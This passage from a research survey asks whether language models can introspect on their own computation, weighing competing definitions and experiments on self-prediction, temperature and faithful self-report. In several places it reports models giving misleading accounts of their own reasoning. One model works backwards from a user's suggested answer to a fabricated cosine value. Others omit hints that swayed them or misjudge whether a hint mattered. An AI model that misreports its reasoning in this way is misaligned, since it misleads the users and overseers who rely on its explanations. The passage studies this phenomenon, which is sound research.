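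A better reply is that later passes draw directly on stored results from earlier ones as well as on the written record. These results can include information that never appeared in the text. When the model explains how it added 36 and 59, some of what it computed while adding is still available. But as Beckmann and Queloz point out, attention at a given layer can use only what the earlier tokens had at the same depth. The early layers of later passes therefore cannot use a result that first appeared in a late layer.

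Zakharova could answer that the software can delete all these stored results and calculate them again from the text, so the text is what matters. But recalculating them is very different from reading notes. It is as if the man with amnesia read his notes and his brain returned to the states it was in this morning. Parfit thought any cause of such links would be enough for what matters in survival, so on his view, the fact that they came through a text would be no objection.

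Zakharova's second argument would apply even to a subject that lasted only a moment. Someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" A model that infers its past state from the style of its own writing could wonder whether that state was its own, because it could draw the same inference from another model's writing. Zakharova is right that inferring one's state from public text isn't introspection. The results a model stores during a conversation are different, because attention in other conversations can't access them. If these results caused a model's report about its own state, the model would not first have to work out whose state it was. So whether models introspect depends on what causes their reports, and the lack of a lasting self doesn't settle the question.

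### What is left without a subject

Suppose a language model contains no subject. Everything researchers have found about its mechanisms would still be true. The small network would still add by rotating around circles, and we could still predict which sums it will get right. A large model could still explain why the wiring caused the fire, and a child could come to understand why by reading the explanation. We could also keep Hills's list as a list of things the system can do.

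If understanding did not require a subject, we would lose the idea that it is an achievement for which someone deserves credit. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks understanding is valuable because it is such an achievement. We would also have less reason to generalise from a good answer. When a person explains one fire well, we expect her to explain the next one, because we assume that both answers come from a single understanding of fire. We can't assume this of the committee that Beckmann and Queloz describe, because it mixes different mechanisms, and we couldn't assume it even if the committee had a subject.

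Even if self-understanding requires a self, we could still ask whether the process that writes the explanation of a sum correctly represents the process that did the adding. Lichtenberg could say that there is adding and a correct account of the adding. Williams would reply that this isn't enough, since the adding might take place in a computer in Berlin and a researcher in Lima might write the account. The two would have to belong to one system, and the account would have to contain what it does because of the adding.

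## What it would take to understand one's own computation

A language model might correctly describe how it added 36 and 59 because it guessed well, because it had read about networks like itself, or because something in it kept track of the adding. Only the last of these looks much like self-understanding, and even that could be shallow. Full self-understanding would plausibly take five things, each added to the ones before:

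1. The system describes itself accurately.
2. The state or process it describes causes the description.
3. It has an advantage over outsiders in finding this out, which is privileged access.
4. It represents the state as a state of its own, which is second-order representation.
5. It grasps how its states lead to its outputs well enough to answer what-if questions.

Researchers disagree about how many of the first four conditions a model must meet to count as introspecting. Much of the dispute is about one example, in which a model judges its own sampling temperature.

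### Judging one's own temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's text more or less random. The network gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks a token with a probability proportional to

exp(score ÷ *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "large" scores 4 points more than "quivering". At a temperature of 0.5, the software is about 3,000 times as likely to pick "large". At 1.5, it is only 14 times as likely.

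Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

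Comșa and Shanahan define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The temperature reports qualify because the setting affected the words, and the model reached its answer by reasoning about those words. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants doesn't qualify. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. Other parts of the account, such as choosing a simple rhyme scheme, might loosely fit what happened, but Comșa and Shanahan thought Gemini was most likely imitating what people say about writing poems.

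A model's report about itself is often accurate even though the state it describes didn't cause it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) because its developers trained it to say so. To find out whether a state causes a report, we can change the state and see whether the report changes too.

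### An advantage over outsiders

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he isn't introspecting. Anyone else could have read the thermometer, just as anyone could have read Gemini's sentence.

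They propose that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfectly reliable. Running on slower hardware doesn't count as using more computation, and they would consider excluding very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron.

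Comșa and Shanahan can reply that a good deal of human introspection might fail the stricter test if, as some philosophers and psychologists think, people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior. But Song and colleagues mainly care about what we gain by asking a model about itself, and we gain little if another model could have told us the same thing using the same amount of computation.

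Under their definition, a model might no longer count as introspecting if someone invented a way to read its activations accurately with little compute, even though nothing in the model had changed. The definition depends on how useful a model's self-reports are at a given time, which is not quite the same as how the model produces them.

A model could in principle judge its temperature better than an outsider. While it writes, it computes a probability for every possible next word, and some of what it computed remains available to later passes. If the software kept picking words to which the network had given very low probabilities, the temperature was probably high. This method would work even if the user had asked for a strange sentence, which would mislead someone who judged by style. An outsider would have to run the model again to recover the probabilities. Whether this method meets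 Song and colleagues' definition depends on whether the computation the model did while writing is counted. If it is, an outsider with a copy of the weights could do equally well with the same amount of computation.

Other definitions choose a different outsider. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has strict privileged access to something if an observer who knows only its input and output texts can't reliably recover it, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2026) compares the model with another model that has the same resources for training and for answering, and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. (The post's header gives the year as 2024, but its own citation gives February 2026.)

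Li adds two conditions. One is self-consistency: the model's descriptions must match its behaviour or its mechanisms. If a medical model changes its diagnosis to agree with the user, it should report that the user's suggestion influenced it. The other is causality in both directions. If developers train the model to stop agreeing with users, its description should change, and if they train it to say that it considers only symptoms, it should start to consider only symptoms. The second direction would make models easier to control, but it seems unnecessary for self-knowledge. A diary can be accurate even if editing it wouldn't change its owner. Li accepts that causality may not be enforceable for every kind of change.

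### Using a state and representing it

A model can have privileged access without second-order representation. Suppose someone asks a model whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel. The model could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. An outsider who didn't know the answer couldn't do this. But the model would be thinking about the riddle and the letter, and need not represent anything as a state of its own.

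Lindsey gives a similar example. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" simply because it is pushed towards that word. Its answer would be accurate, and the stimulation would have caused it, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself. Lindsey therefore also requires that the influence not pass through the model's own written output, and that the report come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state, such as "a thought about love".

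Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and it must come from states that represent something about the model's other representations. They explain the second condition by comparing it to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by multiplying a price by 1.2 to add tax. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them, so it might find that its variable "price" holds text instead of a number and convert it. Language models always use their activations, but to meet the second condition they must also represent them.

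Reports alone can't settle this. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' norm is above a threshold. The norm is the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For an invented case with only two activations, let the normal state be (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, and set the threshold at 7:

| What happens | Activations | Norm | The rule prints the warning |
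|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | (3, 4) | 5 | No |
| Someone adds (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 10 | Yes, correctly |
| A strange prompt, but no tampering | (6, 6) | 8.5 | Yes, wrongly |
| Someone adds (−3, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | No, wrongly |

In an experiment with only the first two situations, the rule gets everything right. It would also pass a test that Lindsey uses as indirect evidence of second-order representation, in which the model has to notice an unexpected thought but not identify it. The last two situations show that the rule responds to large numbers, whatever caused them.

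Singh and colleagues would look for three things as evidence of a second-order state, though they treat none of them as proof. The state responds to different kinds of tampering, other processes use it as information about the model's own processing (to express less confidence, for example), and it tracks tampering even when the usual cue is missing or misleading.

This is partly the frog problem again. Suppose training had favoured the norm detector because it detected tampering. On Millikan's theory, its state could then mean "my activations were altered", which is second-order content, and the strange prompt would cause an error. On Neander's theory, the state would mean only that the norm is large. Singh and colleagues don't choose a theory of content. They say we have no reason to speak of introspection if the detector is the same kind as the network's other detectors.

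### The definitions compared

The definitions give different verdicts on a correct report of a high temperature, depending on how the model arrived at it:

| Definition | The model judges by the style of its sentence | The model judges by the probabilities it gave its words |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Introspection | Introspection |
| Song and colleagues | Not introspection, since an outsider could do as well | Introspection, if we don't count the computing done while writing |
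| Aoki and colleagues | No strict privileged access | Strict privileged access, if the text alone doesn't reveal the temperature |
| Li | Not introspection, since another model could do as well | Only partly, since training the model to say "low" wouldn't change the setting |
| Lindsey | Not introspection, since the influence passes through the text | Still not, since temperature affects the network only through the words picked |
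| Singh and colleagues | Not introspection, since the text is enough | Unclear, since a simple detector for improbable words might produce the report |

Lindsey's verdict in the last column seems too strict. The temperature does act through the text, but the text alone doesn't explain how the model identified the temperature. Li's comparison with another model handles this better, because it allows the model to use its own writing if nobody else could reach the same conclusion from that writing alone.

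### What-if questions

None of these definitions requires a model to know why its states have the effects they do. A model could represent that someone had altered its activations without knowing how this would affect its next answer.

To understand how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to grasp that one part of its network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. It could then predict what would happen if someone disabled either part. Without the part for the last digit, its answer would be close to 95 but might be 93 or 96. Without the estimate, the answer would probably still end in 5 but might be 85 or 105. The school method would fail differently, since a child who forgets to carry the 1 gets exactly 85. Researchers could disable each part to check which method the model used.

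Answering such questions isn't enough if the earlier requirements aren't met. A neurologist may know from textbooks what damage to her own visual cortex would do to her sight. She understands something true about herself, but she learned it the same way her colleagues did, and she would give the same answers about them. A model that had read a paper about how it adds would be in the same position.

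### Programs that describe themselves completely

One might think that nothing could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Programs avoid this by using the same text twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give an example in the programming language Python:

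```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the template itself should go. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. Since `\n` starts a new line and `%%` prints as a single `%`, the output is exactly the two lines above. Programmers call such a program a quine.

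The logician Stephen Kleene had proved something much more general in 1938. For any program *p* that takes two inputs, there is a program *q* such that, for every input *r*,

*q*(*r*) ≃ *p*(*q*, *r*)

where ≃ means that both sides give the same result or that neither ever finishes. In other words, *q* does whatever *p* would do if someone gave *p* the text of *q*. If *p* counts the characters in its first input and adds *r*, then *q* adds *r* to its own length. If *p* checks its first input for mistakes, *q* checks itself. So whatever a program can work out from another program's text, some program can work out about itself.

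Kleene's recursion theorem removes the objection that complete self-description is impossible, but self-description isn't enough for understanding. The two-line program describes itself perfectly without understanding anything. The theorem also shows only that a suitable program *q* exists, and a particular language model may not be such a program.

Chang and Lipson tried to train a neural network to output its own weights. It couldn't output them all at once, because each output takes at least one weight, and usually many, to produce. So they gave the network the position of one weight at a time and trained it to predict that weight's value. Each adjustment that improved the network's predictions also changed the weights it had to predict. With 20,100 weights, training reduced the average error from 0.067 to 0.040, so the copy was still far from exact. The network also relied on about two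 million fixed random numbers that it didn't have to predict. A network whose weights are all zero does the task perfectly, because it always outputs 0.

### A program that does the opposite

A complete description of itself doesn't enable a program to predict its own behavior infallibly. Suppose a program H could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will answer "yes". *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) describes a program N that H gets wrong. N obtains its own code, which Kleene's theorem allows, and runs H to predict what N will do with its current input. If H predicts "yes", N answers "no", and otherwise N answers "yes". H's prediction is therefore always wrong for N, so H cannot exist.

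A simpler case, which needs no programming, is asking a friend, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", she is wrong because she has just answered "no", and if she says "yes", she is wrong because she hasn't. Someone watching could silently predict her answer and be right.

The philosopher Michael Scriven used similar reasoning to argue that a person determined to defy predictions would be unpredictable in principle. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that he had assumed the predictor and the person avoiding prediction could both finish their calculations. If each needs to do slightly more calculation than the other, they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. So for any predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but there may be no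 avoider that defeats every predictor. A larger program could predict N by working out what H will say and reversing it. N can't predict itself this way, because it can't do more calculation than it does.

The argument applies only to systems that consult a prediction of their own behavior and then do something else. A man who says he will order the soup and then orders it has predicted himself correctly, and a model that writes "I will answer in French" can do the same. The argument also doesn't prevent a model from describing something it has already done. When it explains how it got 95, it can't go back and do the addition differently to make the explanation false.

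### Limits of size and order

A forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps, so anyone with the weights can find out what it will do by running it. The more serious limits on a network's knowledge of itself are how much information it can hold and when it can hold it.

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. If its activations for one token at one layer are a vector of 4,096 numbers, also of 16 bits each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, two million times less. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can convey at most 17 bits, so writing out the weights would take about 7.5 billion tokens unless they could be compressed.

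A model that can run programs could open a file of its own weights and analyse it with the tools researchers use. It would then have a complete description of its weights, much as *q* does of its text. But another model could analyse the same file just as easily, so this wouldn't give it privileged access. A network's advantage over a reader of its text is its activations, which hold only a tiny fraction of what is in the weights.

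A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed in the same pass, along with stored results from earlier tokens. In a network with 32 layers, layer 20 could represent something that happened in layer 12, but not what layer 25 will do. Nothing in the pass can represent what the last layer does, because nothing comes after it. Later passes can use a layer's stored results only at that same depth, so few layers remain to turn the late layers' results into a report. Li suggests that a model may need to write some tokens before it can describe what its late layers did. Any internal account must also fit into the 4,096 numbers passed between layers, alongside whatever else the network is computing.

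### What a network could still understand

Together these limits rule out a network that holds a complete, current account of itself in its activations, but understanding rarely requires a complete account. "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" leaves out nearly everything in the 16 gigabytes, yet it is enough to answer the what-if questions about 36 + 59. For that explanation to express self-understanding, the network would have to represent the method in some state while it was adding, and the passes that produced the explanation would have to use that state or a record of it. The network would also need to know enough about the method to say what would happen if part of it failed. None of this conflicts with the argument about program N, and a few numbers might be enough to record which method the network used.

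Such understanding would cover only part of the computation and would often come slightly late. It would also require the computation to have a short description. A method for adding two numbers fits in a sentence, but a network's choice of a move in Go may depend on thousands of small considerations that no sentence could summarise. The network might still be able to report that it was unsure, or that one threat mattered most and how its choice would have changed without it.

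## Do networks' accounts of their behaviour match what they do?

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is a good description of how people do it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the model's own method closely enough to compare it with that description step by step.

### How the model got 95

The researchers could not read the method directly off the network, so they built a "replacement model", which *Circuit Tracing* describes. They swapped some of the network's parts for more interpretable ones trained to do nearly the same job, then traced which units in these parts, called features, activated which others. To learn what a feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated it.

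They found two parallel paths. On one, features for the numbers' approximate sizes activated a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activated another for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, where 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The two results then combined to give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

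| | The method the model described | The method the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so the last digit is 5 | 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The whole sum is near 92 |
| How they connect | The 1 from 15 is added to the tens | Only 95 fits both results |

So the description was roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the rest. The researchers found no step that carried a 1. They also traced the conversation in which they had asked for an explanation, and found the same features active.

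A replacement model is only an approximation, so the researchers tested their account by changing features and watching the output. In one test, the model used the same 6-and-9 feature to help predict the year 1995 in a journal reference. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating it, much as the small network described earlier adds by turning through angles. Neither account resembles carrying, but the two may be compatible, because position along the helix could give a number's rough size while the angle gives its last digit.

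The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also be misleading. In another of the Anthropic examples, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The tracing showed that it had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to the cosine it needed. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

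### Stockings and detergent

People make similar mistakes about themselves. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly all the shoppers said no.

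In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these experiments explained their choices by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way, not by observing the actual causes. The best evidence for this was that outsiders, who had only read or heard about the situation, tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that we have private knowledge of what we are thinking and feeling, and denied only that we can observe the processes that lead to our judgements.

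Critics replied that the comparison was unfair to the shoppers, because the researchers discovered the effect of position by watching many people choose, whereas each shopper chose once. This reasonably excuses the shoppers' mistake, but it also implies that making the choice gave them no special insight into its cause.

The explanation about carrying the 1 fits this account well. Someone who knew how people usually add, but had not seen the model's activations, would say the same thing. A shopper's theory is at least about people like herself, whereas the model's explanation relied on a theory about people even though the model adds quite differently.

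### Planted hints

Researchers can run something like the stockings experiment on a model by introducing the cause themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common method. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the question again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option it didn't choose. If it now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

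Networks' accounts of their behaviour often don't match what they do. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint included in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Models without this kind of reasoning seem to do worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the experiment used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

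The rest of a model's reasoning may be true even if it leaves out the hint. A student who glances at a neighbour's answer may then find a good argument for it and be convinced by that argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But if the model would have answered differently without the professor's hint, reasoning that omits it leaves out the most important part of why the model chose C.

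In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed a model a conversation in which it had given the answer a hint suggested, and asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. They checked its reply against ten runs of each question with the hint and ten without. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the newer and much larger Qwen3.5-397B, both with written reasoning switched off. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model from Anthropic, the same questions about the same conversations.

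The table shows how often each one answered "yes, it would have changed". The first hint was a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute. The second was a cue in an exam question, such as the professor's view.

| Who answers | Opinion hint: answer would have changed | Opinion hint: answer would have stayed the same | Exam hint: answer would have changed | Exam hint: answer would have stayed the same |
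|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

The small model reported every influence, real or not, while the large one reported almost none. Only the large model's answers about exam hints gave any information about whether the influence was real. Opus identified influences more accurately by reading the conversation, as an outside observer would. Opus is a stronger model, so the comparison isn't fair, but its results show that the conversation contained some evidence of the influences.

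Written reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Karvonen and colleagues studied reasoning models in ordinary conversations, without planting anything, and again found cases where the reasoning did not reflect what had driven the answer.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, designed a fairer comparison, in which the outsider gets the same information about the model's behaviour as the model itself.

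They first had a model, such as Llama 70B, do many small tasks. Asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", for instance, it might answer "Togo". They then fine-tuned it on questions about what it would do, such as "If someone asked you to continue this list, what would be the second letter of your answer?", with "o" as the correct reply. They fine-tuned a second model, GPT-4o, on the same number of questions and answers about Llama. Finally, they tested both on kinds of task that neither had seen in this training. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

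Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly only 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples made little difference after the first 10,000. This suggests that Llama had learned more than general facts about its own habits, since GPT-4o should have learned those too. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in self-prediction was less than one percentage point.

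Two further results are hard to explain by memorised habits. Binder and colleagues trained each model only on its most likely answer, yet it also learned something about how likely its other answers were. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a test of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after it was trained on its own behaviour, while GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was still 21.3 points.

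They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new tasks where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with earlier layers working out the answer "Togo" and later layers picking out its second letter. This would be privileged access, since GPT-4o can't run Llama's weights. But, as with the riddle in the previous section, the model need not represent anything as a state of its own.

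Self-simulation also reveals what a model would answer but not why. A model could correctly predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 and still wrongly report that it carries the 1. The method also works only for short answers. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which fits the idea that the whole simulation has to happen within a single forward pass. The training also did not consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

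### Comparing a model with its near twin

Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can without any insight into its own workings, simply because GPT-4o is less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with near-identical ones, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random seed used for training.

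They chose a subject in which a model's inner state is easy to measure. Take the sentences "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A language model gives each a probability, and a model that has learned English grammar should give the first a higher one. The size of its preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two sentences. If the first is 100 times as probable, ΔDirect is about 4.6. We can also ask the model which sentence is better English, and measure how strongly it prefers one answer to the other. This second number is ΔMeta. If a model can consult its own sense of grammar, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows a near twin's.

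In 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, a model's answers about grammar were a poor guide to the probabilities it gave to sentences. The models usually got the grammar right both when asked directly and when judged by their probabilities, so they understood the questions. But on the sentence pairs where models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25, even when both came from the same model. One model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity.

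Song and colleagues got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words. These have no right answer for all models to agree on, so any knowledge a model had of its own preferences would have been easy to detect.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who had to train their models before an advantage appeared. But it shows that a model's answers about grammar can fail to match the knowledge of grammar in its writing. A linguist who asks a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical may learn little about the regularities that govern the chatbot's own sentences.

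Separate experiments on sampling temperature also found no advantage. Comșa and Shanahan had reported that Gemini could tell from a sentence it had written about elephants whether its own temperature was high. Song and colleagues asked two OpenAI models and two later versions of Gemini to write a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants or imaginary creatures, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

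The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the prompt and the sentence. Neither kind of judgment was better than chance, so we learn little from comparing them. But the failure suggests that these four models did not use the probabilities they had given their own words, the clue described in the previous section.

### Predicting the effect of a change

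Someone who understands why she did something can also say what would have led her to act differently. Karvonen and colleagues repeated Binder's contest with questions about what would have changed a model's behaviour, taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

To write the questions, the researchers had an AI agent look for strange behaviour and investigate its causes. In one conversation, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called `randomNum`, whose two inputs were named `max` and `min`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The names had misled it, much as position misled the shoppers. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

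Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because they came from ideas that the agent had chosen to test.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 claims about itself, and trained another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same claims. They repeated this with claims about Llama. On well over a thousand new claims about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. All four trained models matched or came close to Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

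These questions are harder than Binder's, where a model has to simulate only one short answer to say what its second letter would be. A model asked whether renaming the inputs would matter would have to simulate a long answer to a different prompt and compare it with the original. It may be easier for the model to learn which kinds of edit usually matter, and an outsider can learn that from the same examples.

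Some evidence is positive, even for questions about causes. Belinda Li and colleagues found a self-advantage on hint questions with the same two models. Binder and colleagues had found none on hints with GPT-4o and a larger Llama. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that a model must learn its general habits before it can learn to use any private information, which would take more examples when the questions are so varied.

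### Learning to choose before learning to tell

All these experiments compare a model's words with its behaviour or with an outsider's guesses. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network to see whether its reports and behaviour had the same cause.

Their experiment uses a method that Dillon Plunkett and colleagues had developed in 2025. They train a model to make choices for fictitious characters, each with randomly generated tastes that the training examples never state. For example, Prometheus might have to choose between two hotels that differ in room size, noise, guest rating, age and distance from the centre. His taste consists of a weight between −100 and 100 for each of these, and the better option is the one with the higher value of

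U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the hotel's value for it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range.

In an invented example with two attributes, Prometheus gives room size a weight of −100 and noise a weight of 60. Room sizes from 200 to 600 square feet and noise levels from 30 to 70 decibels are each scaled from 0 to 1. A quiet hotel with 500-square-foot rooms and 40 decibels of noise scores −100 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.25 = −60. A loud one with 300-square-foot rooms and 60 decibels of noise scores −100 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.75 = 20, so Prometheus prefers the loud one. Because these preferences are random, a model can't describe them correctly by guessing what a sensible traveller would want.

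In training, the model only answers "A" or "B". The researchers then ask it how heavily it weighted each attribute, in a separate conversation where it can't see its earlier choices. It is never trained on this question. Each character then has three sets of weights: those the researchers chose, those they infer from the model's choices, and those the model reports. Atkinson and colleagues use the correlation between the first two to measure how well the model learned to choose, and the correlation between the last two to measure how faithful its reports are.

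They trained open models of several sizes from the Qwen3 family on 100 characters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, went on to develop faithful reports. It did so late:

| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model had learned most of what it would learn about how to choose, but it could report very little about how it chose. Over the next 2,000 steps, its reports improved greatly while its choices improved only slightly, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The earlier model was like a cyclist who already has the skill of riding but can't state the principles that keep him upright.

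Atkinson and colleagues looked for the difference in the network's layers. Their training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, at each layer. They removed the adapter a few layers at a time and found that the later version stored the characters' tastes five or six layers earlier than the 1,000-step version.

This suggests that a taste may enter the computation late, when it can still affect a choice between "A" and "B" but the layers that turn information into a description can no longer use it.

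To test this, they returned to a 14-billion-weight model that had learned to choose according to its tastes but not to report them. They trained it again with adapters only in its early layers, so that the tastes could not be stored anywhere else. Restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more faithful. To check whether this was just the effect of training fewer weights, they also tried training only the later layers. The resulting reports were either unrelated to the model's choices or tended to state the opposite.

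The same thing may have happened with the sum 36 + 59. Perhaps the layers that produce explanations can't use the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" as a record of the method. But nobody has tested this, and the model might equally have written the explanation people usually give even though those layers could use the information.

### One cause or two

A model's report can be faithful to its behaviour without being grounded in what causes that behaviour. One part of a network might learn to choose small, noisy hotels while another part separately learns to output "small and noisy". Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the same weights were responsible for both the choices and the reports.

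They used the 1,000-step and 3,000-step versions as starting points and taught each version one new character at a time, with the same examples. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported faithfully. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

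The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful ones, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened by switching on only the parts that mattered most for choosing and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on reporting came back. They then did the same in reverse. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence, obtained without reading any reports, that the faithful models' reports and choices have a common cause.

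The measure can't yet reliably tell whether an individual model's reports are faithful. The two groups overlap, and a faithful model can score low, perhaps because it arrives at a correct report by a separate route. All 32 faithful models also derived from the same version of one model, so they aren't 32 independent cases. When Atkinson and colleagues instead compared the 100 characters within the 1,000-step version, the characters it reported more faithfully had more similar scores, but the correlation was only 0.20.

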